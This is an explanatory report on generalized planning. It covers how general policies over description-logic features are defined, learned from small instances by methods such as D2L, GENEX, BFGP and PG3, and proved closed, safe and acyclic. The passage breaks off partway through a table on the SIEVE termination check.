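# Learning policies that provably solve every instance of a planning domain

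## What does it mean for one policy to solve every instance of a domain?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing actions to reach a goal. A planner is a program that takes a description of a situation, the available actions and the goal, and returns a plan, which is a sequence of actions that leads from the situation to the goal. An ordinary plan is made for one problem. For example, a plan for dismantling a tower of five blocks lists the moves for those five blocks, so a tower of six requires a new plan.

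Generalized planning looks for one solution to a whole family of problems. For example, one can take apart a tower of blocks by repeatedly picking up the top block and putting it on the table. This instruction works for any tower because it doesn't depend on particular blocks or a particular height. Researchers want programs to find such instructions automatically, usually from a few small examples. They also want to know whether an instruction works for every problem in the family or only for the ones tested.

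### Domains and instances

A planning problem is described using objects and predicates. Predicates are properties and relations, such as clear(x), which means nothing lies on x, or on(x, y), which means x sits directly on y. Replacing the variables with objects gives an atom, such as on(B, A). A state is the set of atoms that are true at some moment, and any atom not in the set counts as false.

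Action schemas describe what can change. Each has arguments, preconditions and effects. Blocksworld, the standard toy domain, in which a gripper moves blocks around a table, has four schemas. Pick-up and put-down move a block off and onto the table; unstack and stack move it off and onto another block. To unstack x from y, the gripper must be empty, x must be clear and x must be on y. Afterwards the gripper holds x, and y is clear. Replacing the variables with objects yields a concrete action such as unstack(C, B). If a state s satisfies the preconditions of an action, the next state is

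s′ = (s \ Del) ∪ Add,

where Del contains the atoms that the action makes false and Add those that it makes true. The goal is a set of atoms too. A plan solves the problem when each of its actions is applicable in turn and the final state contains the goal.

PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), the input language of most planners, splits a planning problem into a domain file, which holds the predicates and action schemas, and an instance file, which holds the objects, initial state and goal. Two Blocksworld instances therefore share the schema unstack but may have no concrete actions in common, since unstack(C, B) doesn't exist in an instance without a block C.

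The instances that someone wants to solve form an instance class, which is often infinite. Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* that PDDL has no language for describing such a class. Most of the planning literature leaves the class implicit in a fixed collection of benchmark problems or in the code of a program that generates them. The paper's running example is Spanner, a domain in which a man walks along a corridor and collects single-use spanners to tighten loose nuts at the far end. The problem generator only produces one-way corridors with all the usable spanners between the man and the nuts, but the domain file contains neither restriction.

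### Why an ordinary planner does not count

An off-the-shelf planner can solve any instance of Blocksworld, given enough time and memory. In their conference tutorial *Learning General Representations to Act and Plan*, Geffner and Bonet (2026) ask whether a standard planner is therefore already a solution.

A planner combined with a domain model is, in a loose sense, already a general solution. *A review of generalized planning* (Jiménez, Segovia-Aguas and Jonsson, 2019) classes this combination as a "non-specified" generalized plan. It covers everything its input language can express, but it does not contain the next action to take. Finding that action requires a new search on every instance, and the search can grow exponentially with the number of objects. *AI Planning* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2024) judges general solutions by the share of interesting tasks they can handle and by the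 computation needed to turn them into a concrete plan for a new task. Broader solutions usually need more computation. A compact general policy is attractive because it would be broad yet need little computation on each new instance, since the search happens beforehand and the agent then only has to follow the policy.

The field began with attempts to put loops into plans. Earlier work on such plans had relied heavily on theorem proving. *Planning with Loops* (Levesque, 2005) separated generating a looping plan from verifying it afterwards. *Learning Generalized Plans Using Abstract Counting* (Srivastava, Immerman and Zilberstein, 2008) again produced plans with a guarantee. Its algorithm takes a plan for one instance, folds the repeated steps into loops, and returns the result with a description of the instances it is certain to solve. In one example, a van and a truck deliver monitors and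 servers in matching pairs. A plan for ten pairs takes 110 actions, and direct search becomes impractical as the numbers grow. From a plan for six pairs, the algorithm derived a loop that works for infinitely many instances, provided there are equal numbers of monitors and servers and at least three of each.

Hu and De Giacomo's *Generalized Planning* (2011) gave a definition that did not depend on any particular notation. It defined a generalized planning problem as a finite or infinite set of ordinary planning problems, and its solution as a single plan that reaches the goal in all of them. In the paper's example, a robot in a row of cells must get to the last cell, B. The plan "move right until you observe B" solves a row of any length, although the state spaces of a three-cell row and a five-cell row are formally unrelated. Under this definition, the problems share only what the agent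 can do and what it can observe. Blocksworld instances do not share even their concrete actions, so a policy for Blocksworld has to refer to something else that stays constant across instances.

### Features and rules

The usual choice is features, which are functions that have a value in any state of any instance of the domain. Boolean features are true or false, and numerical features count something, so their values are 0, 1, 2 and so on.

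Nobody has to invent the features by hand, because a grammar can build them from the predicates of the domain. Francès, Bonet and Geffner (2021), in *Learning General Policies from Small Examples Without Supervision*, use one taken from description logic, a family of logics for reasoning about classes of objects. Predicates with one argument supply concepts, which stand for sets of objects. Predicates with two arguments supply roles, which stand for sets of pairs. The grammar then combines them:

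- The complement of a concept contains all the other objects, and the intersection of two concepts contains the objects they have in common.
- The transitive closure of a role, written on⁺ for the role on, contains every pair that a chain of one or more steps connects. If C is on B and B is on A, then on⁺ also contains the pair (C, A).
- The expression ∃R.K contains every object that stands in relation R to some member of the concept K.

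Each predicate also has a goal version, which refers to the goal instead of the current state. If the goal is clear(A), the concept clear_g stands for the set {A}. Counting the members of a concept gives a numerical feature, or a Boolean one if the count never exceeds one. Distance features give the smallest number of steps along a role from one set of objects to another. The grammar can produce infinitely many expressions, so in practice a limit on their length keeps the pool finite.

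Suppose block A is on the table, B is on A and C is on B, and the goal is clear(A). The role on contains the pairs (C, B) and (B, A), and on⁺ adds (C, A). The concept ∃on⁺.clear_g therefore contains B and C, the two blocks above the target A. The size of this concept, n, is 2 here and would be 49 in a tower of fifty blocks with the target at the bottom. The Boolean feature H is true when the gripper holds a block.

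A policy consists of rules over such features. From here on, this report uses the version in *Learning General Policies From Examples* (Bonet and Geffner, 2025), where a rule has the form C ↦ E, with conditions C and effects E. The conditions test whether a Boolean feature is true or false and whether a numerical one is zero or positive. The effects state how features change: p and ¬p mean that p is true or false afterwards, n↑ and n↓ mean that n goes up or down by any amount, and a question mark, as in n?, permits any change or none. A transition from a state s to a state t is compatible with the rule if s meets the conditions and the features change from s to t as the effects prescribe. A feature that the effects leave out must keep its value.

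Bonet and Geffner's policy for clearing a block has two rules, which can go by the names "pick" and "put":

- Pick: {¬H, n > 0} ↦ {H, n↓}
- Put: {H} ↦ {¬H}

When the gripper is empty and a block is above the target, pick allows any move that fills the gripper and lowers n. Only lifting a block from above the target does both. When the gripper is full, put allows any move that empties it and leaves n unchanged. On the tower of three, the policy runs as follows.

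| Move | Situation afterwards | H | n | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | C on B, B on A, gripper empty | false | 2 | |
| unstack(C, B) | B on A, gripper holds C | true | 1 | pick |
| put-down(C) | B on A, C on the table | false | 1 | put |
| unstack(B, A) | A clear, gripper holds B | true | 0 | pick |
| put-down(B) | all three blocks on the table | false | 0 | put |

After the first move, the gripper could also set C back on B, but this would raise n from 1 to 2. The policy excludes the move because n does not appear in the put rule, which means that put must leave n unchanged. After the third move, the policy allows the gripper to set B either on C or on the table, because both leave n at zero. Block A is already clear at that point, and after one more move the gripper is empty and neither rule applies.

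A policy is the set of transitions compatible with at least one of its rules, which don't name actions. Geffner and Bonet describe it as a classifier that sorts transitions into good and bad, and an agent may take any good transition available to it. The rules also don't use exact numbers. The two features H and n allow only four combinations of conditions (gripper full or empty, n zero or positive), and every state of every block-clearing instance falls under one of them. A two-line policy can therefore apply to an infinite class of instances, though this doesn't guarantee that it solves them.

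### Closed, safe and acyclic

A reachable state is a dead end if no sequence of actions leads from it to a goal state, and alive if it is neither a dead end nor a goal state. A run of a policy starts in the initial state and follows transitions the policy allows. The run is maximal if it goes on forever or stops in a state where the policy allows no move. A policy solves an instance if every maximal run is finite and ends in a goal state, and it solves a class if it solves every instance in the class. An agent following such a policy therefore reaches a goal state no matter which of the allowed moves it chooses.

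This requirement can be split into three properties. A policy is closed if it allows some move in every alive state it reaches. It is safe if it never reaches a dead end. It is acyclic if it has no infinite run. Because an instance has only finitely many states, an infinite run would have to revisit a state. Bonet and Geffner state the following theorem.

*A policy solves a class of instances if and only if it is closed, safe and acyclic on every instance in the class.*

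Suppose the policy has the three properties on some instance, and take any maximal run. The run is finite because the policy is acyclic, so it has a last state. That state cannot be a dead end, because the policy is safe. It cannot be alive either, because a closed policy would allow another move there and the run would not be maximal. So it is a goal state.

Now suppose that the policy solves the instance, so every maximal run ends in a goal state. An infinite run would be maximal but would never end in a goal state, so there are no infinite runs and the policy is acyclic. If the policy reached an alive state and allowed no move there, a maximal run would end before reaching a goal, so the policy must be closed. If a run entered a dead end, it could never reach a goal, so the policy must also be safe. The same argument applies to each instance of the class.

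No policy can solve a class that contains an unsolvable instance, because that instance's initial state is a dead end.

The block-clearing policy meets all three conditions. It is closed because it allows a move in every alive state. If the gripper holds a block, put allows it to place the block on the table, which empties the gripper and leaves n unchanged. If the gripper is empty, the target must have at least one block above it, or the goal would already be reached, and pick allows the gripper to lift the topmost block of that tower. The policy is safe because Blocksworld has no dead ends, since the gripper can always take an arrangement of blocks apart and rebuild it. It has no infinite runs because every pick lowers n by one, no rule raises it, and picks alternate with puts. A run lasts exactly 2n moves if the gripper starts empty and 2n + 1 if it starts full. This argument holds for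 any number of blocks.

A small change can destroy any of the three properties. If put is replaced with {H} ↦ {¬H, n?}, the gripper may lift C, set it back on B, and repeat this forever. The altered policy is still closed and safe, but it is no longer acyclic. Bonet and Geffner use the original and altered policies to introduce structural termination, a property of the rules alone that excludes infinite runs in every instance, whatever the features stand for.

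Francès and colleagues give an example of a policy that is not closed. A truck on a grid has to fetch a package and take it to a target cell. For the first leg, the policy has the rule {¬carrying, d > 0} ↦ {d↓}, where d is the distance to the package, so the truck should move closer to the package until it reaches it. But a move towards the package can also change the truck's distance to the target cell. If that distance is another of the policy's features, the rule forbids the move because it doesn't list that change, and the truck can get stuck. Adding a question mark for the second distance fixes the rule by allowing that distance to change.

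Safety is the issue in Spanner. The man can only walk one way down the corridor, so if he passes a spanner that he will need, he has entered a dead end. This becomes apparent only at the far end, when he has a loose nut to tighten and no spanner.

Whether a policy solves every instance depends on which instances the class includes as well as on the policy's rules. Francès and colleagues also give a version of the block-clearing policy in which put has the extra condition n > 0. *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* (Bonet and Geffner, 2023) defines the block-clearing class so that the gripper starts empty. On that class the extra condition does no harm, since the last pick already clears the target. But if the class also includes instances in which the gripper starts out holding the target, the policy fails on them. A held block does not count as clear in the usual encoding,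 so the goal is not yet met, but H is true and n is zero, so neither rule applies and the policy cannot make a first move. The policy that Francès and colleagues' system actually learned has a separate rule for this case.

### Training instances, test instances and all instances

"The policy solves Blocksworld" can be a claim of very different strength, depending on which instances the speaker has in mind.

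The weakest version of the claim is that a policy solves the instances it was learned from. For the method of Francès and colleagues, this is a theorem. Any policy the method returns solves every training instance from every solvable state, not just from the initial state. The theorem covers only the finite training set, which for block clearing is a single instance with five blocks.

Coverage is the share of a set of test instances that a policy solves. For full Blocksworld, where the goal can be any complete arrangement of the blocks, Francès and colleagues learned a policy from instances with five blocks, and it solved all 100 random test instances with 10 to 30 blocks. This is good evidence that the policy captures something real about the domain, and it would be enough for many purposes, but the result concerns only 100 instances. If the goal were only to clear one block, a program that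 repeats its unstacking step at most 1,000 times would also solve all 100, but it would fail on a target with 1,001 blocks above it. Tests therefore cannot prove that a policy solves every instance, however many it passes, although a single failure would disprove it.

Showing that a policy solves every instance takes an argument about the whole class, like the one above for the two-rule policy. Francès and colleagues report their test runs in the body of the paper and give correctness arguments, written by hand, in an appendix. Such arguments take expert work, even when the tests go well. Stein and colleagues recount that language models wrote Python programs with full coverage on the test data of 14 domains, but people then had to analyse the programs manually to find out whether they solved every instance.

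They define a generalized plan as a program that takes an instance and returns a sequence of actions. The plan is complete if, for every instance that satisfies the validity constraints, the actions are applicable in order and the final state satisfies the goal. A proof of completeness has to establish this. The validity constraints formally describe the instance class, which PDDL does not do, so somebody has to write them down. If they admit a Spanner instance with two loose nuts and one usable spanner, no program can solve that instance and the completeness theorem is false. Coverage is much easier to measure because it requires only a set of test problems, but without a description of the class, a coverage figure doesn't establish which instances, if any, the result extends to.

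### An extreme case of generalization

In ordinary machine learning, the test data come from the same source as the training data, and the standard statistical guarantees depend on this. Planning breaks this assumption because new instances may contain any number of objects. Chen and colleagues therefore treat generalization in planning as an out-of-distribution task, in which the test cases differ in kind from the training cases. Geffner and Bonet call the infinite case "extremal".

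Five distinct blocks can stand on a table in 501 different arrangements of towers, and ten blocks in 58,941,091. A learner that has seen every arrangement of five blocks has therefore seen almost none of what is possible with ten, and however large its training instances are, all but finitely many block counts are larger. Drawing the training instances from a distribution over all sizes doesn't solve this problem. Any such distribution gives very tall towers a vanishingly small probability, so a policy can fail on every tower above some great height, and thus on infinitely many instances, while its expected error is close enough to zero to make it nearly perfect by the usual standards of machine learning.

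A policy can still solve every instance because its features are coarse. A five-block instance already contains states with the gripper full and empty and with n zero and positive, and it shows how a pick or a put changes those values. If larger instances bring no new kind of situation, a policy that is correct for five blocks is correct for all of them. That condition depends on the domain, and the training data cannot confirm that it holds.

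Geffner and Bonet argue that a policy usually can't be derived from a description of the class alone, because a domain does not come with a specification of its intended states. The Blocksworld predicates, for example, permit a state in which A is on B, B is on C and C is on A, which is physically impossible, and first-order logic is not expressive enough to rule out such states in general. The remaining option is to find a policy that solves a few small instances and expect it to solve the rest, and sometimes a proof can then show that it does.

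## How are general policies learned from a few small instances?

A learner starts with a domain, a few small instances and a pool of candidate features. It must choose which transitions the policy allows and which features distinguish them from the rest. These choices depend on each other because most instances have many solutions, and only some follow a pattern that a few features can express. A learner that commits to the wrong solutions may find no compact policy even if one exists.

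### Choosing moves and features together

Francès and colleagues use a logic solver to make both choices at once. In the satisfiability problem, or SAT, a solver looks for true-or-false values of variables that make every formula in a list true. In weighted Max-SAT, only some formulas are compulsory. Each of the others has a weight, and the solver looks for values that satisfy all the compulsory formulas while minimizing the total weight of the others that are false.

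Their system, D2L, first generates every reachable state of each training instance and every transition between those states, and it marks the goal states and dead ends. It then builds the feature pool from the grammar, up to a limit on complexity. The complexity w(f) of a feature f is roughly the number of symbols in its expression, and the limit was 8 in all but one domain. The logic problem has these variables:

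- Select(f) is true if the policy uses the feature f.
- Good(s, s′) is true if the policy allows the transition from s to s′.
- V(s, d) is true if the state s carries the label d, a whole number that acts as a countdown to the goal.

The compulsory formulas make the policy closed, safe and acyclic on the training instances, and they tie its moves to its features:

- Every alive state has at least one good transition, which makes the policy closed.
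- No good transition leads into a dead end, which makes it safe.
- Every solvable state s has exactly one label d, with V*(s) ≤ d ≤ δV*(s), and every good transition leads to a state with a lower label. Here V*(s) is the length of the shortest route from s to a goal. Since labels only fall, no run can return to an earlier state, so the policy is acyclic.
- For every pair of a goal state and a non-goal state, some selected feature is true or positive in one and false or zero in the other.
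- If one transition is good and another is not, some selected feature changes differently across the two.

The last of these is the separation clause. In symbols, for all transitions (s, s′) and (t, t′),

Good(s, s′) ∧ ¬Good(t, t′) → Select(f₁) ∨ … ∨ Select(fₖ),

where f₁, …, fₖ are the features in the pool that change differently across the two transitions.

The tower with C on B, B on A and A as the target shows how the clause works. Once the gripper has lifted C, it can either put C on the table or set it back on B. Suppose the solver has selected only H, which is true when the gripper is holding a block. Both moves turn H from true to false, so they must be both good or both bad. They can't both be bad, because the state needs a good transition and these are its only two. But if setting C back on B is good, the labels must fall when the gripper lifts C and fall again when it returns C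 to the same place, which is impossible. The solver therefore has to select another feature, such as n, the number of blocks above the target, which rises when C goes back on B but not when it goes on the table.

Because of the formula about goal states, the policy that D2L learned for clearing a block has a third feature, which is true when the target is clear. H and n can't distinguish the non-goal state in which the gripper holds the target itself from the goal state in which it has just lifted the last block off the target, since H is true and n is zero in both.

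After the solver finishes, D2L turns each good transition into a rule. The rule's conditions record which selected features are true or positive before the transition, and its effects record how they change. D2L then merges duplicate rules. The optional formulas penalize each selected feature f by w(f), so the solver returns the policy whose features have the lowest total complexity.

In Gripper, a robot with two grippers carries balls from room A to room B. D2L learned a policy from one instance with four balls and 1,140 transitions. Out of a pool of 835 features the solver selected three: R is true if the robot is in room B, m counts the balls it carries, and b counts the balls not yet in room B. The policy has four rules, each with the additional condition b > 0:

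- {¬R, m = 0} ↦ {m↑}: pick up a ball in room A.
- {¬R, m > 0} ↦ {R}: go to room B.
- {R, m > 0} ↦ {m↓, b↓}: drop a ball there.
- {R, m = 0} ↦ {¬R}: go back to room A.

This policy carries one ball at a time and leaves the second gripper unused. Starting in room A, it needs 15 moves for four balls, while the shortest plan has 11. The labels permit this because δ was 2 in all the experiments, so a run may take up to twice as long as necessary. Francès and colleagues allowed longer runs because many domains have no compact policy that is also optimal.

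| Domain | Training instances | Transitions | Features in pool | Features selected | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing a block | 1 | 1,161 | 532 | 3 | 3 |
| Stacking one block on another | 1 | 1,852 | 1,412 | 5 | 7 |
| Gripper | 1 | 1,140 | 835 | 3 | 4 |
| Collecting rewards on a grid | 1 | 432 | 514 | 2 | 2 |
| Delivering packages by truck | 2 | 42,473 | 1,373 | 4 | 6 |
| Visiting every cell of a grid | 1 | 2,396 | 188 | 2 | 1 |
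| Spanner | 3 | 10,777 | 764 | 3 | 2 |
| Running a lift (Miconic) | 2 | 4,706 | 1,073 | 4 | 5 |
| Blocksworld without a gripper | 2 | 4,275 | 1,896 | 3 | 1 |

In the table, rules with the same conditions count as one, so the single Blocksworld rule has four alternative effects. All nine policies also solved the larger test instances.

Learning took two seconds for Gripper but 51 minutes for the delivery domain, almost all of it inside the solver. The separation clause adds the most work, because it compares transitions in pairs and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of transitions. D2L reduces the number of pairs by treating transitions as one if no feature in the pool distinguishes them, which cuts Gripper's 1,140 transitions to 61. It also adds separation clauses only when a candidate solution violates them. In Blocksworld this cut the number of clauses from 9.3 million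 to 390,000.

### Why simple policies tend to generalize

Features are penalized for length to help the policy generalize. A large pool contains expressions that pick out accidental details of the training instances, and a policy with enough of these could treat every training state as a separate case and would probably fail on the first new instance. There are far fewer short expressions than long ones, so a handful of short ones is unlikely to sort a thousand transitions correctly by coincidence. If it does, the better explanation is that the features reflect how the domain works. Bonet and Geffner report that policies generalize poorly when the search for the solution with the lowest total penalty is relaxed.

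But this argument only shows what is likely, and it fails when the training instance is too small. For example, suppose the goal is to clear block A and the only other block is B. A fails to be clear only when B is on top of it or the gripper holds it, and in both situations every available move makes A clear. The policy {¬c} ↦ {c}, where c is true when the target is clear, therefore satisfies all the compulsory formulas with a single feature. In a tower of three with the target at the bottom, no single move clears the target, so this policy allows no move. A policy that also uses H and n can handle such towers, but on the two-block instance these two features only add complexity.

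Training instances therefore have to be large enough to avoid such accidents and small enough for D2L to generate all their states. Francès and colleagues found that any instance with five blocks was enough for clearing a block, and any instance with four balls was enough for Gripper. Choosing instances takes more care when those of the same size can differ in structure. For Spanner, they used three instances with the spanners in different places.

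The training instances also affect which expressions the pool contains. D2L discards an expression if it picks out the same objects as an earlier one in every training state, and it treats a count as Boolean if the count never exceeds one in those states. Two expressions that agree on every state with five blocks may disagree on states with six, but D2L will already have discarded one of them. The simplest policy built from the remaining pool may then be wrong for larger instances, even though the original grammar could express a correct one.

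### Generalizing a planner's solutions

D2L can't train on large instances because it has to generate every reachable state. Bonet and Geffner's 2025 method avoids this by choosing moves and features separately. A planner chooses the moves, and a fast algorithm then looks for features that fit them.

The planner first solves one training instance, and the transitions in its plan become the first good transitions. The learning algorithm, GENEX, then treats the choice of features as a hitting set problem. Given a collection of sets, a hitting set shares at least one member with each of them, and the task is to find a cheap one. Here the sets contain features:

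- For each good transition, there is a set of the features that change across it.
- For each pair of a good and a bad transition, there is a set of the features that change differently across the two.
- For each pair of a goal and a non-goal state in the good transitions, there is a set of the features that tell them apart.

At each step, GENEX greedily adds the features that hit the most remaining sets relative to their complexity. It uses only features that fit an ordering called stratification, which rules out infinite runs. For the task of clearing a block, the first plan had seven transitions and gave 14 sets to hit. GENEX hit them all with two features from a pool of 13,579, which produced a policy with two rules. The algorithm itself ran for a hundredth of a second, and the whole process took ten seconds.

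A single plan visits few states, so the first policy often fails elsewhere. A second program, WRAPPER, finds such failures by running the policy, and then repairs them:

- If the policy reaches an alive state where it allows no move, the planner supplies one, and WRAPPER adds it to the good transitions.
- If the policy reaches a state from which the planner finds no plan, WRAPPER treats the state as a dead end and adds the last transition to the bad ones.

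GENEX then selects features again. When the policy solves the current instance, WRAPPER tries it on all the training instances. If it fails there, WRAPPER moves on to another instance or combines several. In Spanner, one bad transition was enough to obtain a policy that solved all 270 training instances.

Bonet and Geffner tried the method on 34 domains and found policies for 20 of them. In 14 of these, the final policy grew out of a single plan, sometimes with repairs. The pools held up to 262,509 features, against fewer than 2,000 for D2L. These are some of the successful runs:

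| Domain | Training instances | States seen | Features in pool | Features selected | Rules | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 5 | 60 | 6,154 | 3 | 4 | 8 seconds |
| Collecting rewards | 207 | 1,119 | 249,122 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 minutes |
| Spanner | 270 | 2,160 | 13,679 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 minutes |
| Logistics with one truck | 67 | 363 | 262,509 | 5 | 8 | 32 minutes |
| Blocksworld with a gripper | 5 | 129 | 100,897 | 7 | 24 | 3.6 hours |
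| Sokoban with one stone | 8 | 67 | 115,214 | 15 | 50 | 7.8 hours |

The Blocksworld instances had ten blocks each and millions of reachable states, of which the learner saw 129.

Three of the 14 failures were runs that reached the 12-hour limit. In the other 11, the planner made a move that changed no feature in the pool, so no rule could distinguish the state before the move from the state after it. In Rovers, a planetary exploration domain, this happened on the first attempt, with 190,064 features available. Bonet and Geffner believe that longer expressions would not help in most of these cases, because the grammar cannot express the features that a general policy needs. Apart from a few extensions such as transitive closure, the grammar covers only what first-order logic can express with two variables and counting.

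Bonet and Geffner report "verification" times for a finite check that runs the policy on every instance in the training collection and confirms that it reaches the goal. For the task of visiting every cell of a grid, the check covered 460 instances and took about 16.5 of the 18.5 minutes. Stratification proves that the policy never runs forever on any instance, but nothing tests whether it always has a move and avoids dead ends outside the collection.

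Passing verification on the training instances can be weak evidence that a policy is general. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes stones around a warehouse, the learned policy passed on all eight training instances, but it needed 50 rules to do so, and Bonet and Geffner themselves describe it as highly overfit.

They also tested 14 of the policies on much larger instances. Wherever a policy allowed no move, a limited search looked for a nearby state that its rules allowed. With this search, all but one of the policies solved every instance. The exception was the policy for Childsnack, a domain about making and serving sandwiches, which solved only 41.7% of its instances. The Blocksworld policy, trained on ten blocks, solved all 30 instances with 20 to 45 blocks but needed the search on some of them, so it is not closed on its own.

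### Searching through programs

A general policy can also be a program. In *Generalized Planning as Heuristic Search*, Segovia-Aguas, Jiménez and Jonsson (2023) search for planning programs, which are short numbered lists of instructions. Each line contains an action, a jump to another line or a command to stop.

Because concrete actions differ from instance to instance, planning programs refer to objects through pointers. A pointer is a variable that holds an object's position in the instance's list of objects. If i is a pointer, pick(i) picks up the ball i points to. Other instructions move a pointer forwards or backwards, copy it, or compare two pointers or two values. The outcome sets two flags, one for a zero result and one for a positive result, and jumps can depend only on these flags. The number of possible instructions depends on the domain and the number of pointers, but not on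 the number of objects. If the number of lines is also fixed, the number of programs to search is finite, however large the instances are.

The search algorithm, BFGP, begins with an empty program and runs it on all the training instances. When execution reaches an empty line, BFGP creates a new program for each instruction that could go there. It discards a program that fails on even one training instance, either by stopping short of the goal or by looping forever. This never discards a solution, because the failed run used only lines that were already filled in, so every completed version of the program would fail the same way. BFGP keeps the remaining programs in a queue, which it can order by how far the final values of their runs are from the values in the goal.

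With this ordering and ten training instances of 2 to 11 balls, BFGP found an eight-line program with four pointers for Gripper in ten seconds. The robot picks up the current ball in room A, takes it to room B, drops it and returns. The program then advances the ball pointer and jumps back to the start, until no balls are left.

This is the same strategy as D2L's, but it depends on the initial state. If the robot started in room B, the program would skip the first ball. In this system, an action whose preconditions don't hold leaves the state unchanged, so the opening "pick" would have no effect, and the pointer would move to the second ball after the robot returned to room A. D2L's rules work from any reachable state because they test the current state before every move.

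Segovia-Aguas and colleagues used nine domains, most of them ordinary programming tasks such as reversing a list or computing Fibonacci numbers. Ordering by distance to the goal was the only one of nine single criteria that produced a program in every domain within an hour. Sorting was among the hardest tasks and took 45 minutes. The resulting program has only 11 lines, but the researchers call it complex to interpret, so a short program isn't necessarily easy to check by hand. All nine programs passed tests on larger instances, including Gripper with up to 1,011 balls and sorting with up to 111 numbers.

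### Scoring a policy that almost works

A search for a general policy depends on how it scores unfinished candidates. *PG3* (Yang, Silver and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for policies written as ordered lists of rules. Each rule names an action and the conditions for taking it, and the first rule that applies determines the next action. The search starts with an empty list and repeatedly edits it by adding or deleting a rule or a condition, or by deriving a new rule from a plan that disagrees with the candidate.

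Their example is a forest with a marked trail. The agent may walk on the trail or across open ground, and rocks that it has to climb over sometimes block the trail. The policy "follow the trail and climb over any rocks" solves every instance. Suppose the search has found a policy that follows the trail but doesn't climb. This policy needs only one more rule to be a solution, but it does badly on two natural scores. It gets zero for the number of training problems solved, because it stops at the first rock. It also gets a low score for agreement with a planner's solutions, because the planner often leaves the trail for a shorter route.

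The second problem can affect any method that generalizes a planner's solutions, since the planner has no information about which solutions follow a simple pattern. PG3 addresses this by guiding the planner with the candidate policy. Steps that follow the policy have zero cost, and all other steps have their normal cost, so the resulting plan follows the policy wherever this leads towards the goal. PG3 then counts the steps at which the plan departs from the policy. In the forest, the plan stays on the trail and departs from the policy only to climb rocks, so the incomplete policy gets a good score.

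Yang and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that this score never overestimates how many edits separate a candidate from a solution. In this setting, a policy is a table with one entry per state, and an edit changes one entry. The theorem doesn't carry over to rules, where one edit can change the policy's behaviour in many states.

Yang and colleagues compared the scores for learning rules in six domains, with ten random repetitions and 30 larger test problems in each. PG3 found policies that solved every test problem in all six domains, and the average time to find a good one ranged from 1.5 seconds to about seven minutes. Scoring policies by the number of problems they solved worked in two domains and led to zero coverage in the other four. Scoring them by agreement with the planner's own solutions gave 90% coverage in Ferry, where those solutions happen to follow a simple pattern,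 and between 10% and 56% elsewhere. Counting unachieved goals, a score that Yang and colleagues took from earlier work on BFGP, did best after PG3. It reached full coverage in three domains but took over an hour and a half in Ferry, compared with 16 seconds for PG3.

### What is certain when learning ends

The methods differ in what they guarantee about a policy they return, and also in what follows if they find none.

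| Method | Guarantee for the result | Meaning of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| D2L (Max-SAT) | It solves every training instance from every solvable state. | No suitable policy exists over the feature pool. |
| GENEX with WRAPPER | It solves every instance in the training collection and never runs forever on any instance. | A suitable policy may still exist. |
| BFGP | It solves every training instance from its initial state. | No program with that many lines and pointers does so. |
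| PG3 | None; it is the best-scoring policy found. | A suitable policy may still exist. |

D2L's solver considers all combinations of features and moves, so if it fails, none of them gives a suitable policy. A suitable policy must solve the training instances from every solvable state, distinguish goals from other states, and never take more than δ times as many steps as necessary. BFGP's search is also exhaustive within its limits, given enough time and memory.

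Bonet and Geffner gave up completeness for speed. GENEX on its own is complete. If it fails, no stratified policy that can recognize goal states fits the given good and bad transitions. But WRAPPER and the planner choose those transitions, and a different choice might have worked. The tutorial by Geffner and Bonet reports that the Max-SAT method succeeded on Blocksworld without a gripper and that the newer method timed out on it, though the two encodings may differ.

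D2L, BFGP and PG3 do not guarantee correctness on instances outside the training set. Bonet and Geffner note that establishing it still requires analysing the finished policy. Francès and colleagues did this by hand, giving proofs for eight of their nine domains and an informal argument for Spanner. This was feasible because their policies have at most seven rules over five features. A policy with 50 rules over 15 features, like the one for Sokoban, would be much harder to analyse.

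## How can a policy be shown never to run forever?

Of the three conditions for solving an instance class (closed, safe and acyclic), acyclicity is the hardest to establish. Whether a policy is closed depends on single states, and whether it is safe depends on single transitions once the dead ends are known. Acyclicity, as Bonet and Geffner point out, isn't a local property. Each move may be reasonable on its own, such as lifting block C off block B or setting one block on another, but the run can still return to a state it has already visited after any number of steps.

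D2L's countdown labels exclude cycles only on the training instances. Nobody can label the states of infinitely many instances, so a general proof has to work with the rules and features. For the block-clearing policy, the four combinations of H (a full or empty gripper) and n (some or no blocks above the target) form a graph whose edges are the policy's moves. The graph contains a cycle in which the gripper picks and puts forever while n stays positive. This cannot happen with a real tower, because every pick lowers n, but the graph records only whether n is zero or positive.

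### Counters that change by unknown amounts

Qualitative numeric planning adds counters, which are numerical variables that are never negative, to ordinary planning (Bonet and Geffner, 2019, *Qualitative Numerical Planning*). Actions raise or lower counters by unspecified amounts, and a policy can only test whether a counter is zero or positive. An action can lower a counter only if that counter is positive.

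Every change to a counter must be at least some fixed number ε > 0, unless it brings the counter to exactly zero. Without this restriction, a counter could shrink from 1 to ½ to ¼ and so on, never reaching zero. For features that count objects, ε is 1.

So no run can lower a counter infinitely often while raising it only finitely often. Let v be the value of a counter X after a run raises it for the last time. Each later decrease subtracts at least ε or brings X to zero, so X reaches zero after at most v/ε decreases, rounded up. No action can lower it then, and nothing raises it again.

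Bonet and Geffner also prove a converse. Suppose a policy can go around a loop in the graph forever, and every counter that falls in the loop also rises in it. Then there are amounts for which a real infinite run exists, because each rise can be large enough to offset all the decreases before the next one. Under qualitative changes, a loop is therefore guaranteed to end exactly when some counter falls in it and never rises.

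### Deleting edges until no cycle is left

Srivastava and three co-authors turned this fact into an algorithm, SIEVE, in 2011. In the version that Bonet and Geffner use for rule-based policies, the graph has one node for each combination of Boolean features being true or false and numerical features being zero or positive. An edge connects two nodes if some rule allows the transition, and its label lists the rule's effects. SIEVE works on strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes that can all reach one another. Any infinite run eventually stays inside one component. The algorithm repeats three steps:

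1. Compute the components of the graph.
2. Find a component and a numerical feature n such that some edge in the component lowers n and no edge in it has the label n↑ or n?.
3. Delete the edges in the component that lower n, since no run can use them infinitely often.

If the graph ends up without cycles, SIEVE accepts the policy. If cycles remain and step 2 finds nothing, it rejects the policy.

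For the block-clearing policy, let E and F stand for an empty and a full gripper, and let + and 0 show whether n is positive or zero. The graph has four edges:

| Edge | Rule | Change in n |
|---|---|---|
| E+ → F+ | pick | falls |
| E+ → F0 | pick | falls |
| F+ → E+ | put | none |
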